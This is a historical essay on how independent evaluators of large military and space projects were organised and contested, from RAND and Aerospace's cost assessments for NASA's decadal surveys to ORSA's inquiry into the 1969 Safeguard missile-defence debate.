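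Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too; the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how its members rank those two; and no member may dictate every result. The theorem bears on the specification problem because an analyst working for a divided organisation may find no single objective to maximise.

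If RAND had chosen research for its immediate use to the Air Force, it might not have supported work on Arrow's question. But RAND could have funded such theory without conducting any evaluations, so his theorem is stronger evidence for the value of giving researchers freedom than for the value of systems analysis.

### Warnings to analysts

RAND's staff wrote a good deal about how analyses go wrong. Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann's "Ten Common Pitfalls" began as a "diatribe against certain common practices", before they softened it and removed the classified and personal examples. They gave related warnings in a talk for a one-week RAND course meant to make Air Force audiences more critical of the analyses they received.

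In *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, Kahn and Mann (1957) thought that almost any honest and technically competent person could do useful wartime operations research. But in systems analysis, where far less is fixed in advance, they wrote that "competent, honest people often don't do very well".

They described the result of a good systems analysis as a considered opinion, somewhere between intuition and scientific fact, whose reasoning other people can follow. At its worst, a systems analysis is a long rationalisation of something the analyst had already decided, hidden behind charts and technical language. They also warned against "modelism", or caring more about the model than about the world it represents. In their last chapter they discussed what their own worked example had left out, including unconventional tactics, forces of mixed types and changes over time.

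Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, argued that modelism arises because analysts spend most of their time on calculation, which is also the easiest part to teach, and so forget that choosing the question and inventing good alternatives matter more. *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959), another RAND paper, likewise puts the question ahead of the model and advises analysts to revise their work. Quade (1966), in *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis*, distinguished difficulties in the problem, such as uncertainty and things nobody can quantify, from those the analyst introduces, such as bias.

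A few colleagues had more basic doubts. In an internal RAND paper, *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned that under the conditions of the time such analyses might do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft. RAND's independence gave its staff room for this kind of dissent, but it could also make them insular. *American Heritage* describes an isolated group, confident of its own importance, that spread the idea that its way of thinking about nuclear weapons was the only legitimate one.

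### RAND's analysts in the Pentagon

Robert McNamara had just read *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, by Hitch and McKean, when he became Secretary of Defense in 1961. He hired Hitch, Rowen and another RAND economist, Alain Enthoven. Hitch took charge of the defence budget, and Enthoven later led a systems analysis office. Their planning, programming and budgeting system grouped spending by purpose, so that McNamara could compare weapons that did the same job, such as bombers and missiles, whichever service wanted them.

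These men had advised the Air Force at RAND, and now they judged its proposals, along with the Army's and Navy's, for the person who decided what to buy. RAND's anniversary history admits that this sometimes strained relations with the Air Force, still RAND's main sponsor.

Many officers resented the influence of civilian analysts. In 1963 General Thomas White, a former Air Force chief of staff, publicly attacked the civilian "defense intellectuals" as overconfident and inexperienced. White had received recommendations from a large RAND study a few years earlier. His complaint was partly about authority, since officers could no longer ignore an analysis they thought naive.

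The analysts could answer that nobody had much experience of these weapons. Kahn and Mann had already made this argument with a comparison to Admiral Nelson, whose flagship at Trafalgar was forty years old and still as good as most of the ships around it. An officer in Nelson's position could learn his trade by practising it, which was impossible for an officer planning for missiles that did not yet exist.

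Critics also accused the analysts of making arbitrary assumptions. Wohlstetter had answered, before McNamara's time, that military staff studies made assumptions too, and that people complained about the ones in systems analyses because they could see them. Enthoven later defended the Pentagon office in a similar way, saying that the services could inspect and dispute its calculations and that McNamara made the decisions. This is a good argument for showing one's work, but the services were still at a disadvantage, because they had to persuade a Secretary who had hired the people whose calculations they disputed.

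A stronger objection is that analysts neglect whatever they cannot count. INFORMS, which is sympathetic to the field, concedes that typical systems analyses of the 1950s and early 1960s dealt poorly, or not at all, with political, psychological and organisational effects. Analysts could state their assumptions openly and still leave these effects out. RAND later tried to include more of them in its policy analysis.

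### How RAND is funded now

RAND's trustees voted in July 1966 to end its exclusive focus on military research, and it now works for many sponsors. Cause IQ, which compiles data on non-profits, lists RAND's total revenues as $467.2 million and its latest filing as the year to September 2023. Gifts are a small part of its income. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners* reports $9.9 million in gifts for 2020. Cause IQ added 51 grants to its records for RAND in January 2025, and the largest it mentions is $3.6 million from the Gates Foundation.

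The Air Force work continues as Project AIR FORCE, a federally funded research and development center (a body with a long-term government sponsor and special rules to protect its independence). Its contract still includes money for research that RAND staff propose, such as Vick and Ashby's history of the air base studies. But according to an essay on the history website Bunk, RAND's military reports have lost much of their early influence, and its fundamental research in science and technology has mostly stopped.

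## How were systems engineers kept independent of the companies that build?

Bell Telephone Laboratories separated its systems engineers from its designers, although both groups worked for the same owners. American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), which had a near-monopoly on telephone service in the United States, owned half of the laboratories, and its manufacturing company, Western Electric, owned the other half. According to the American Institute of Physics, the laboratories began in 1925 and mainly designed and supported the equipment that Western Electric built for AT&T's telephone companies.

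*A Historical Perspective on Development of Systems Engineering Discipline* (Hossain, Jaradat and colleagues, 2021) describes three groups at Bell Laboratories: systems engineering, design and development, and pure research. According to the paper, Bell was probably the first organisation to use the term "systems engineering". The systems engineers had their own vice president, Estill Green, whose recollections appear in a memoir published by the National Academies.

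Arthur Hall, a Bell engineer, described the work in 1962, and INCOSE summarises his account. Systems engineers first studied what a whole programme needed. They then defined a particular problem, chose objectives, compared possible systems and picked the best, and later repeated this in more detail. While other engineers developed and tested the parts, the systems engineers continued their studies, and they kept refining the system after it entered service. They could therefore find out whether their choices had been good. RAND's analysts could not do this for nuclear war, because the war they studied never happened.

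The systems engineers were not independent of the manufacturer, but this was less of a problem at AT&T because its telephone companies had to operate the equipment for years. A poor design would cost the group money whichever department had favoured it. The systems engineers also did not need to see the secrets of competing manufacturers. The US government, which bought its weapons from competing companies, had neither advantage.

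### Who should direct the missile builders?

Before the 1950s, the Air Force relied on aircraft manufacturers to design its aircraft and supervise the subcontractors. An intercontinental ballistic missile also needed advanced electronics and computing, in which these manufacturers had less experience. Nor had the Air Force given missiles much thought. In an interview for NASA (1999), the engineer Simon Ramo recalled that the Air Force was "totally dominated by the idea" of delivering hydrogen bombs from crewed aircraft.

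Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had studied physics together at the California Institute of Technology. They started a company in 1953, according to Ghost Metropolis' *Ramo-Wooldridge, Systems Engineering, and the Information Age*, part of an online history of Los Angeles. Both men served on the Teapot Committee, a group of scientists led by the mathematician John von Neumann that advised the Air Force on missiles. (Hossain and colleagues mistakenly name Ramo as its leader.) In February 1954 the committee reported that a long-range missile was feasible.

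Neither the Air Force nor industry had enough expertise to manage such a project. A 1964 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine likewise says that no management organisation "in uniform or out" could do the job. The Air Force hired Ramo-Wooldridge to assemble scientists and engineers, analyse the missile as a whole and direct the technical work of the companies building it. Air Force officers kept control of the contracts. The new company thus gained a central role in a programme its founders had helped to recommend.

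The Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware for the missiles it supervised, because the firm could see other companies' designs and ask for changes to them. If it had also sold guidance equipment, it could have profited by finding fault with a competitor's.

The ban did not satisfy the competitors, because Ramo-Wooldridge could still learn from their designs and use the knowledge in other markets, or in missiles if the Air Force ever lifted the ban. In 1957 the company put its missile work into a division called Space Technology Laboratories. A year later Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products, a parts manufacturer that had financed it from the start. Space Technology Laboratories became a separate subsidiary, but its profits still went to a company that made hardware.

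In 1959 a US House subcommittee led by Chet Holifield investigated the arrangement and recommended giving the work to a non-profit body. The Air Force set up the Aerospace Corporation in June 1960. Aerospace had no shareholders and manufactured nothing, so companies could show it their designs with less fear of creating a competitor. Space Technology Laboratories stayed with its parent company, kept some of its missile work and could now compete for hardware contracts.

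RAND had left Douglas Aircraft for much the same reason twelve years earlier. A ban on building hardware might have been enough for an occasional adviser, and RAND mostly advised the Air Force on what to buy, but Ramo-Wooldridge worked with the builders every day and needed far more of their confidential information.

Air defence produced a similar body. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) describes SAGE, a system that sent data from a network of radar stations to large centres, where computers helped human operators direct the defence. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, developed much of it. Making the radars, computers and weapons work together was a long engineering job poorly suited to a university, and in 1958 a new non-profit, MITRE, took it on. MITRE had plenty of work afterwards, because the Air Force began nearly two dozen more command systems in the late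 1950s, most of them descended from SAGE.

### The rules for federally funded centres

The US government now has about 40 federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Aerospace runs one and MITRE runs several. Many of the others are scientific laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, so evaluating whole designs is only part of what FFRDCs do.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (FFRDCs) sets the main rules. An FFRDC must meet a special long-term need that government staff and ordinary contractors could not meet as effectively. The sponsoring agency gives it unusual access to government staff and facilities and to data, including suppliers' confidential data. In return, the FFRDC must be objective, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. It may not use its privileged access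 to compete with private companies, and it may work for other agencies only when the private sector can't supply the work.

These rules are looser than the 1960 settlement. A university, a non-profit or even an industrial firm may run an FFRDC, as long as the centre is autonomous or a clearly separate unit of its parent.

A sponsoring agreement lasts up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it after a review. The reviewers consider whether the agency still needs the centre, whether anyone else could do the work, and how well and how cheaply the centre has done it. The Energy Department uses the operating contract as the agreement, under a clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024). The Federal Acquisition Regulation's revised *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025) gathers the FFRDC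 rules into one subpart, which covers reviews, closures and limits on new centres.

Congress also limits the number of staff-years of technical work that the Defense Department may buy from its FFRDCs each year. These ceilings stop the centres from expanding indefinitely into work that companies want. But when a centre reaches its ceiling, the department has to postpone some evaluations or give them to someone else, even if it has the money.

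Companies that sell technical advice have an obvious complaint about FFRDCs, which receive work without bidding for each task. For ordinary research contracts, the regulation requires officials to promote competition by opening bidding to other qualified organisations. An FFRDC's sponsor has no competing offers to show whether the centre costs too much or whether another group would do the work better.

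FFRDCs may also be reluctant to criticise their sponsors. An earlier federal definition applied only to bodies that got at least 70% of their money from the government, and many centres each depend on a single agency, which also reviews them and decides whether they continue. RAND's president could stand up to the Secretary of the Air Force in 1962, but a centre that its sponsor could easily replace would find that harder.

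The regulation justifies long relationships on the grounds that continuity attracts good staff, preserves their knowledge of the sponsor's needs and lets them respond quickly. The missile programme suggests that long relationships also help keep systems engineers independent. If the Air Force had put technical direction out to tender every few years, the likely bidders would have been companies that also wanted to build missiles, and each new winner would have seen its competitors' secrets.

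This is a good reason to exclude manufacturers, but not a reason to avoid comparing an FFRDC's costs with those of other non-profits. The rules against competing with industry mainly protect the companies and do little to help an evaluator who has to give the sponsor bad news.

### How Aerospace assesses a space mission

About once a decade, the National Academies, a private organisation that advises the US government, bring together scientists in each field of space science to recommend missions to NASA. They long published these surveys under the name of the National Research Council. Emmons (2017) told a NASA committee in *Aerospace Support to the Decadal Study Large Mission Concept Teams* that earlier surveys had no procedure for checking the costs supplied by a mission's advocates. Large missions then cost far more than the surveys had assumed, which left less money for everything else.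 In 2008 Congress required independent estimates of lifetime cost and technical readiness "whenever possible", wording now in the U.S. Code (2010).

The Academies hired Aerospace to make these estimates after a competition for the first contract. The National Research Council's *New Worlds, New Horizons in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2010) describes how the astronomy survey protected the company's independence. Aerospace worked as a consultant to the council and did not join the survey committee. Committee members could supply technical information and criticise drafts, but Aerospace alone was responsible for the final figures. The committee then decided whether to accept them.

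NASA sponsors the surveys, so most of the money for the assessments comes from the agency that will use them. NASA also paid for the design studies for the 2011 planetary survey. According to the National Research Council's *Vision and Voyages for Planetary Science in the Decade 2013-2022* (2011), NASA knew what the studies contained but did not direct them or take part in the ranking.

The National Research Council's *Cost and Technical Evaluation of Priority Missions* describes the planetary survey's procedure. Five panels of scientists proposed 26 missions. Engineers at four design centres, including NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), developed the more promising ones, and a panel member worked with each team to protect the scientific aims. The survey's steering group chose 13 missions for Aerospace to assess. Aerospace's staff received the full design studies and could ask the panel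 member for more information, but they did not have to reconcile their figures with the design team's.

Aerospace's engineers began by looking for immature technology and for designs with too little spare weight or power. Spacecraft tend to get heavier as engineers work out the details. The National Academies' *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015) reports that the mass of 20 missions grew by 37% and their cost by 56% between an early design stage and launch. If a team had allowed for less growth than past missions had needed, Aerospace increased the allowance and then checked whether the heavier spacecraft would need a bigger rocket.

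Other staff compared the schedule with those of similar missions and multiplied any likely delay by the project's monthly spending. To estimate the hardware cost, they used several cost models and the prices of comparable equipment that NASA had already built. They estimated management, testing and other work mainly from past missions. The total was roughly

estimated cost = hardware and other work + reserves + cost of design growth, delays and a bigger rocket.

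Suppose a team estimates that its mission will cost $1 billion and take 60 months to build. Past missions suggest it will take 72 months, and the 12 extra months add $180 million at $15 million a month. A bigger rocket adds $100 million, and larger reserves, based on past experience, add $170 million. The estimate rises to $1.45 billion, although nobody has found a mistake in the design.

Aerospace treated these amounts as uncertain and calculated a probability for each possible total. The committee used the 70th percentile, the figure with a 70% chance of covering the final cost. Before presenting the results, Aerospace checked that it had treated all 13 missions alike. It revised the results after hearing the committee's comments, and for at least four missions it examined cheaper alternatives that the committee suggested.

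### How far did the estimates differ?

For three space missions in the 2010 astronomy survey, Aerospace's cost estimates averaged 55% more than the projects' own. Aerospace gave the projects only a 10% to 15% chance of staying within their own estimates. In the planetary survey, advocates of a mission to Jupiter's moon Europa expected it to cost $3.4 billion. Aerospace estimated $4.7 billion, 38% more, as a member of the survey committee recalled in the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned in Decadal Planning in Space Science* (2013).

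The advocates' optimism is only one reason for these gaps. A design team estimated the cost of the spacecraft as drawn, while Aerospace allowed for how the design was likely to change. An estimate with a 70% chance of covering the final cost will also normally be higher than one with an even chance. NASA's record still favours Aerospace's approach, since the 20 missions overran by 56% even when measured from a later stage of design.

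The planetary committee used only Aerospace's figures when it considered five large missions:

| Mission | Aerospace's estimate, in 2015 dollars | The committee's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mars rover to collect samples | $3.5 billion | First, if NASA can do it for about $2.5 billion |
| Jupiter Europa Orbiter | $4.7 billion | Second, if the mission shrinks and NASA's budget grows |
| Uranus Orbiter and Probe | $2.7 billion | Third |
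| Venus Climate Mission | $2.4 billion | Only if a higher-ranked mission cannot fly or more money appears |
| Enceladus Orbiter | $1.9 billion | As for Venus |

The previous survey, in 2003, had recommended only one large mission, the one to Europa. The committee found it hard to rank the Mars and Europa missions by scientific value per dollar. It put Mars first because NASA could spread the work of returning samples over three missions and two or three decades, while splitting the Europa mission would save little. With the budget NASA then expected, the committee would have NASA fly the Mars rover and the Uranus mission, for a total of $5.2 billion, and leave out Europa. Replacing Uranus with the full Europa mission would have raised the total to $7.2 billion. The committee published no ranking based on the advocates' figures, so we cannot tell how much Aerospace's estimates affected this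 order.

In the Mars assessment, Aerospace also identified a problem that studying either of the mission's two rovers alone would not have exposed. NASA and the European Space Agency each planned a capable rover, and one landing system was to deliver both. Aerospace found that fitting two such large rovers would require a major redesign of the existing landing system, at a much higher cost.

NASA asked JPL to look for a cheaper way to explore Europa. JPL commissioned an assessment from Aerospace, which concluded that one design met many of the scientific goals for about half the cost. SpaceNews reported that Clipper, a spacecraft that would fly past Europa 32 times without orbiting it, would cost an estimated $1.98 billion to $2.2 billion, excluding launch. When Europa Clipper launched, its estimated cost through 2034 was $5.2 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *Europa Clipper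 Cost Chart*.

The later figure is more than twice the earlier one, and launch costs and inflation explain only part of the increase. The 2011 survey had warned that Aerospace's method allowed for unexpected technical trouble but not for managers who let a mission become more ambitious. This time JPL had also paid for the assessment of its own redesign, though one case cannot show whether that affected the estimate.

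Aerospace did better with ground-based telescopes. It had little experience with them, but the 2015 review found that it had correctly predicted the approximate cost growth of two giant ones. Advocates have called the estimates too pessimistic, but Persinger (2019) said in *TRACE*, a presentation for Aerospace, that results so far did not support this criticism.

### Objections to the assessments

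A participant at the 2012 workshop described in *Lessons Learned* complained that Aerospace produced "the wrong costs for the wrong missions". NASA often flies a simpler version of the mission a survey recommends. If the simpler version keeps 90% of the science at 50% of the cost, it offers 1.8 times as much science per dollar, so a survey that considers only the expensive version may rank the mission too low.

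Contact with the design teams might have prevented some of these errors. But Aerospace did not deal directly with the teams in the 2010 survey, and in the planetary survey the council's confidentiality rules prevented the committee from sharing results with them. Jay Bookbinder led the proposal for the International X-ray Observatory, which the 2010 survey ranked fourth among large space projects. He said his team had designed the observatory before the survey settled its scientific goals, and he thought they could easily have designed a simpler and cheaper one if they had known the goals.

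David Bearden, a manager at Aerospace, thought this was too strict. He had seen Aerospace staff talk freely with JPL's engineers during the Europa redesign, and believed that both sides learned from it without compromising the assessment. His view deserves some caution because he was judging his own company's independence, but advocates could at least correct factual mistakes without negotiating the final figure.

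Detailed assessments also encourage scientists to specify a mission too early. The National Academies recommended a quick, rough estimate for many missions, followed by a full assessment of the few that need one. In the 2013 solar physics survey, Aerospace's results strongly influenced the ranking because only a few workable choices remained.

In later surveys, assessors put more weight on technical risk. The National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023) explains that they do so because the designs used for costing often differ from what NASA eventually builds. That survey started with 33 missions and sent 17 to Aerospace.

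Aerospace had also supported the teams preparing large missions for the 2020 astronomy survey before assessing those missions for the Academies. Early help can improve a design, but it makes the adviser a less independent judge of it. The company also uses its own confidential models and databases, so outsiders cannot fully repeat its calculations. The 2020 survey had some protection against this. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023), its panels reviewed the past projects that Aerospace used for comparison. For the largest space missions, they also had the teams' own estimates and a separate evaluation by a NASA group.

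## Who settles a dispute between evaluators?

In the space surveys, Aerospace estimated the costs and a committee decided whether to accept its figures. The US Senate had no comparable arrangement in 1969, when it was deciding whether to pay for Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptors meant to protect American nuclear missiles from a Soviet attack. Eminent scientists gave conflicting calculations, and the critical vote was 51 to 50 in favour.

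The argument over missile defence was already ten years old. Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, recounts that every past and present presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director met at the White House in January 1967 and agreed that the country should not build a nationwide defence against Soviet missiles. That September, McNamara nevertheless announced Sentinel, a lighter nationwide system against a hypothetical Chinese attack. When the Army began acquiring land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities, experts who had recently left the government joined local citizens in opposing it. The Nixon administration then regrouped essentially the same weapons as Safeguard and assigned them to protect Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, but by then, according to Doty, no expert was neutral.

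### Need, adequacy and political value

Doty separated three questions that the senators had to answer. Did the land-based missiles need a defence? Would Safeguard be an adequate one? And would possessing it achieve a political goal worth the price and risk?

The need for a defence depended on how fast Soviet forces would grow over the next five to ten years, how many of the 1,054 American land-based missiles they could destroy, and whether the surviving bombers and submarines could still retaliate. To judge whether Safeguard was adequate, evaluators had to ask whether its radars would work amid nuclear explosions, whether an attacker could exhaust its interceptors, and whether the same money would buy more protection elsewhere.

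Safeguard's supporters argued mainly that it was needed and left its technical merits largely unexamined. Its opponents accepted that more numerous and accurate Soviet missiles might make Minuteman obsolete, perhaps within a decade, but argued that enough other American weapons would survive to devastate the Soviet Union. They argued mainly that Safeguard was inadequate, because it would give Minuteman little protection even if it worked perfectly. The administration gave only one political argument, that Safeguard would be a bargaining chip in arms talks, and nobody seriously challenged it.

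A senator could therefore have accepted the supporters' whole case about the danger to Minuteman and still voted against Safeguard.

### How many missiles would survive?

The most famous disagreement was over whether missile defence was needed. Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's study of bomber bases, calculated that about 5% of the land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1975. George Rathjens, a professor at MIT, put the figure at about 25%. The expected attack involved 420 to 500 SS-9s, which were very large Soviet missiles.

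The basic formula is simple. If n warheads are heading for one silo, the underground shaft that holds a missile, and their results are independent, then

chance that the silo survives = (1 − r × k)ⁿ

Here r is the chance that a warhead arrives, and k is the chance that it destroys the silo if it does. A standard approximation for k is

k = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

C, the measure of accuracy, is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. R is the greatest distance at which the explosion destroys the silo. R grows with the cube root of the warhead's explosive power and shrinks as the silo gets harder (more resistant to blast).

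Doty gives Wohlstetter's value of k as 95%. Some other inputs appear in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a set of letters in the journal of ORSA, the American operations research society. The Pentagon had said that an SS-9 could carry three five-megaton warheads, while Rathjens used one-megaton warheads. The table's remaining values are illustrative, with 500 missiles attacking 1,000 silos and one missile in five failing.

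| Warheads on each missile | Accuracy and silo hardness | Retargeting after failures? | Silos that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five megatons | k = 95% | Yes | 4% |
| Three of five megatons | k = 95% | No | 15% |
| Four of one megaton | Unchanged, so k = 64% | No | 24% |
| Four of one megaton | Silos twice as hard, so k = 48% | No | 38% |
| Six of one megaton | C 20% smaller, so k = 80% | No | 5% |

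Retargeting means replacing a failed missile by giving its targets to one that works. In the example, the 400 working missiles carry 1,200 warheads. With perfect retargeting, 800 silos receive one warhead each and 200 receive two, so about 40 silos survive. Without retargeting, the attacker aims two warheads each at half the silos and one each at the rest, but a fifth of the warheads never arrive, so about 150 silos survive.

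Rathjens made some small errors, but the gap between 5% and 25% could have arisen without them. Doty thought high school mathematics would have brought the two men to the same result if they had started from the same assumptions.

They disagreed about which assumption mattered. Rathjens said in June 1969 that the main difference was retargeting. Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey replied that Wohlstetter had also done the calculation with one-megaton warheads and no retargeting, and got essentially the same answer. The last row of the table shows how this could happen if each missile carried more, and more accurate, warheads.

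Wohlstetter described the methods of retargeting as well known, but Rathjens knew of no evidence that the Soviet Union used them. Richard Garwin, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1969, pointed out that the Pentagon had rejected a proposal to use retargeting for Minuteman. If he had been a Soviet planner, he would have required two warheads for every silo. With the example's figures, this would leave about 6% of the silos intact without any retargeting, but it would take 667 missiles.

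Doty was more troubled by the figure of 500 missiles. Safeguard was useful only against an attack of roughly that size, because enough Minutemen would survive a much smaller attack without a defence, and a much larger one would overwhelm the system. A growing Soviet force would soon exceed that range. Garwin added that the attackers could target the two radars on which the defence of Minuteman depended. A break-even calculation of the kind RAND's analysts prized would have been more useful to the senators than either percentage.

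Hoeber and McGarvey objected that the United States could expand its defence as the threat grew, which is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that only the attacker adapts. But the Senate was voting on Safeguard as proposed, and Garwin compared that proposal to selling a climber a 200-foot rope for a 300-foot descent. Safeguard's opponents had suggested a cheaper defence designed specifically for missile silos, and Garwin believed that the Pentagon had since come to agree with them.

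According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the Soviet Union first deployed a missile with several independently aimed warheads in 1974 and was adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force in the mid-1970s. At that rate, adding the 1,500 warheads in the table's first row would have taken three years, so the Soviet Union probably could not yet have launched an attack on that scale in 1975.

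### ORSA investigates

In November 1969 Wohlstetter, a member of ORSA, asked the society to examine aspects of professional conduct in the debate. *Ethics in the practice of operations research* (Engel, 2001) names the six people who wrote the resulting guidelines, including Engel and Hugh Miser, who edited the society's journal. The society invited Rathjens and two MIT colleagues, Steven Weinberg and Jerome Wiesner, to take part. They refused, and later declined an offer to publish their comments on a draft.

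The report filled a special issue of the journal in September 1971. It began with about ten pages of guidelines. The first few pages of these reappear in *Advantages and Limitations of Computer Simulation in Decisionmaking*, a 1973 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress. Under the guidelines, analysts had to agree with the client at the outset on what a study would leave out, and check how far the results depended on uncertain assumptions. The written report had to state the main assumptions, the alternatives considered and any inaccuracies in the data. Analysts also had to write a technical version that other specialists could examine. Anyone reviewing a colleague's study had to make realistic demands and avoid personal attacks.

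The committee judged the Safeguard testimony in a 63-page appendix. It praised Wohlstetter, severely criticised Rathjens, and also faulted Weinberg, Wiesner and, to a lesser extent, the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Some of the complaints were substantial. The three MIT professors had counted the cost of all twelve Safeguard sites as the cost of defending Minuteman, and Wiesner had wrongly claimed to be using the official probability of destroying a silo. The committee also found that the administration had mostly avoided the question of how easily an enemy could counter the defence, but the committee itself spent less than two pages on this and related issues.

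Five members of ORSA's council (which had 12 members according to Doty, 13 according to Miser) objected to the society taking on a "quasi-judicial function" towards individuals. They also wanted referees to review the report before publication. Miser answered that the report had received more review than an ordinary paper, and that the minority had not disputed any of its findings.

Garwin supported the minority. He compared the inquiry to a court with no rules, no limits on its jurisdiction and no protection for the accused. He argued that any court sometimes makes mistakes, so a person who can repeatedly bring opponents before one will eventually harm innocent ones. Doty said that none of the six people the committee faulted belonged to ORSA or considered himself an operational researcher. The journal replied that Rathjens had for years listed "operations analysis" as a professional specialty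 in a directory of scientists.

Paul Gottfried, an ORSA member, made the best case for the inquiry. Scientists who testify to Congress or write in newspapers rely on their professional reputations, but no referee checks what they say there, and the public cannot judge it. He thought review by other professionals was the only way to enforce standards. His argument supports publishing corrections, but it does not show why the society also had to judge individuals' conduct.

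### Was the inquiry too narrow?

Doty's main criticism was that the committee had confined itself almost entirely to the question of need, and had not even asked whether bombers and submarines could make up for lost missiles. This excluded most of the opponents' case and favoured the side that had concentrated on Minuteman's vulnerability. Douglas Brooks, another ORSA member, called choosing an inappropriate framework the "cardinal sin in operations research" and thought the debaters had committed it too.

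Leslie Edie, ORSA's vice president, answered that the committee understood how little of the problem it was covering, and that reviewing all the testimony on American defences would have been far beyond its means. Miser added that ORSA's charter made it responsible for professional standards in operations research, not for judging the whole system, and that an error in a calculation is still an error when the question is minor.

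This is not a good defence, because the committee decided which Soviet tactics were plausible as well as checking arithmetic and the use of data. Panofsky had argued that the Soviet Union could not realistically use submarine-launched missiles to hold Minuteman in its silos while also attacking the bomber bases. The committee wanted anyone who disputed that such an attack could work to show that every reasonable way of carrying it out would fail.

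It proposed a similar rule for the whole debate. Supporters of the defence would have to find one reasonable set of future conditions in which it was desirable, while opponents would have to show that it was undesirable in every such set. R. Stanley La Vallee, who otherwise welcomed the inquiry, compared this to a test for licensing medicines that a drug would always pass if it helped one kind of patient, even if it harmed everyone else. Garwin pointed out that people deciding whether to buy car insurance consider the cost of the policy and the chance of a claim, not merely whether they can imagine an accident.

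Philip Morse, ORSA's first president, dissociated himself from the report for a more basic reason. His wartime group had learned that designers typically overestimated the effectiveness of their weapons by a factor of three. Until analysts had data from battle, their predictions could be wrong by as much as a factor of ten. Nobody had such data for nuclear war, so he thought it unscientific to argue over the difference between 5% and 25%. He preferred to trust people with broad experience of evaluating strategic weapons. But experienced people disagreed about Safeguard too, and he left members of Congress to judge whose experience to trust.

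The report did not settle the dispute. With one exception, all the well-informed supporters of the defence whom Doty knew approved of the report, and all the well-informed opponents criticised it. The White House sent ORSA a letter of congratulation.

### What became of the guidelines

The guidelines were less divisive than the appendix. Churchman's *Preface to the Discussion of the ORSA Guidelines* (1972) invited members of The Institute of Management Sciences to discuss the guidelines and leave the dispute aside. Wagner's *Commentary on ORSA Guidelines* (1972) praised their clarity. Peters, Nelson and colleagues (1972) were more critical in *Reflections on the ORSA Guidelines*, where they responded with a story and a poem. They found the language inappropriate and thought an analyst could follow the guidelines and still behave inhumanely.

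GAO wanted the Defense Department to adopt similar rules for reporting studies. It had surveyed 132 of the department's computer models, deliberately including many of the larger and more heavily used ones. Of these, 45% had never been reviewed by an independent professional, and 49% had never had a sensitivity analysis, although 81% used considerably uncertain data. The department endorsed the principles but replied that its existing directives were adequate. GAO had also recommended regular independent reviews of the models, which might have helped more than another set of reporting rules.

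The guidelines did not become a lasting code of ethics. In 1994 *Model World*, a column in a journal for practitioners, complained that neither ORSA nor The Institute of Management Sciences had one. In Britain, The OR Society now asks members, in its *Ethical Principles*, to aspire to present evidence honestly and without bias.

Edie wrote that ORSA would begin no more investigations until it had settled its policy on them. It is unclear whether any professional society has since held a similar inquiry into a policy dispute.

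Doty preferred that experts question each other before Congress voted. He proposed that congressional committees hire a small, balanced group of respected scientists for each two-year session. The scientists would keep out of public debate on the subjects before their committee. They would help choose witnesses, question them at hearings, demand written answers where necessary and write an assessment afterwards. A committee could also ask the National Academy of Sciences for a report. In two such exercises in the 1960s, panel members had to defend their draft papers to one another in private, and the papers changed considerably as they revised them.

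ORSA's report appeared two years after the vote. Doty's panels could have questioned both sides early enough to influence the vote, asking whether the system was needed and adequate. But the panels would have needed capable scientists who had not taken sides, and by Doty's account none were left by 1969. A committee would have had to appoint its panel before the dispute became public, or keep permanent advisers, as Congress began to do when it created its own technology assessment office in 1972.

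## What did operations research and systems engineering reward?

ORSA's inquiry into the Safeguard debate was unusual material for the society's journal, *Operations Research*. In 1952, the journal's first year, most of its papers described applications. Reisman and Kirschnick (1994), in *The devolution of OR/MS*, classified later volumes of the journal and its rival, *Management Science*, on a five-point scale. (OR/MS stands for operations research and management science, which most people now treat as one field.) In both journals' 1962 volumes, "untested theory" filled more than half the space and "true applications" filled 30%.

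University researchers build careers on journal articles, so what journals accept affects researchers' choice of topics. Sodhi and Tang (2008), in *The OR/MS Ecosystem*, describe one formula for getting published: take a published model, slightly change or generalise its assumptions, and prove more results. An evaluation of a whole design rarely fits this formula, because it may combine several known methods and reach conclusions that apply to only one organisation. Sodhi and Tang write that universities and leading journals praise multidisciplinary research but push researchers towards narrower work, because scholars consider multidisciplinary work less rigorous or less innovative.

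### The natural drift

By the early 1990s many operations researchers thought their field was in crisis, usually because the journals carried too much theory and too little practice. Corbett and Van Wassenhove (1993) proposed a different diagnosis in *The Natural Drift*. They divided the field's work into three types. Management consultants solve a client's problem with standard methods. Management scientists develop new results for other researchers. Management engineers work between the two, on practical problems that require adapting existing tools in a fundamentally new way.

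Suppose a hospital wants to schedule its nurses better. A consultant would install a standard scheduling program. If the wards share staff in a way no program allows for, an engineer would have to rework the method. Without visiting a hospital, a scientist might prove that one class of scheduling problems can be solved quickly.

Corbett and Van Wassenhove hypothesised that the field had drifted towards both ends, leaving the engineering in the middle underdeveloped. This would harm the theorists too, because management engineers show them which practical problems still need new methods. Blackett's convoy study belongs in the middle because he used real records to answer a question for which no standard method existed, and his answer applied to convoys in general.

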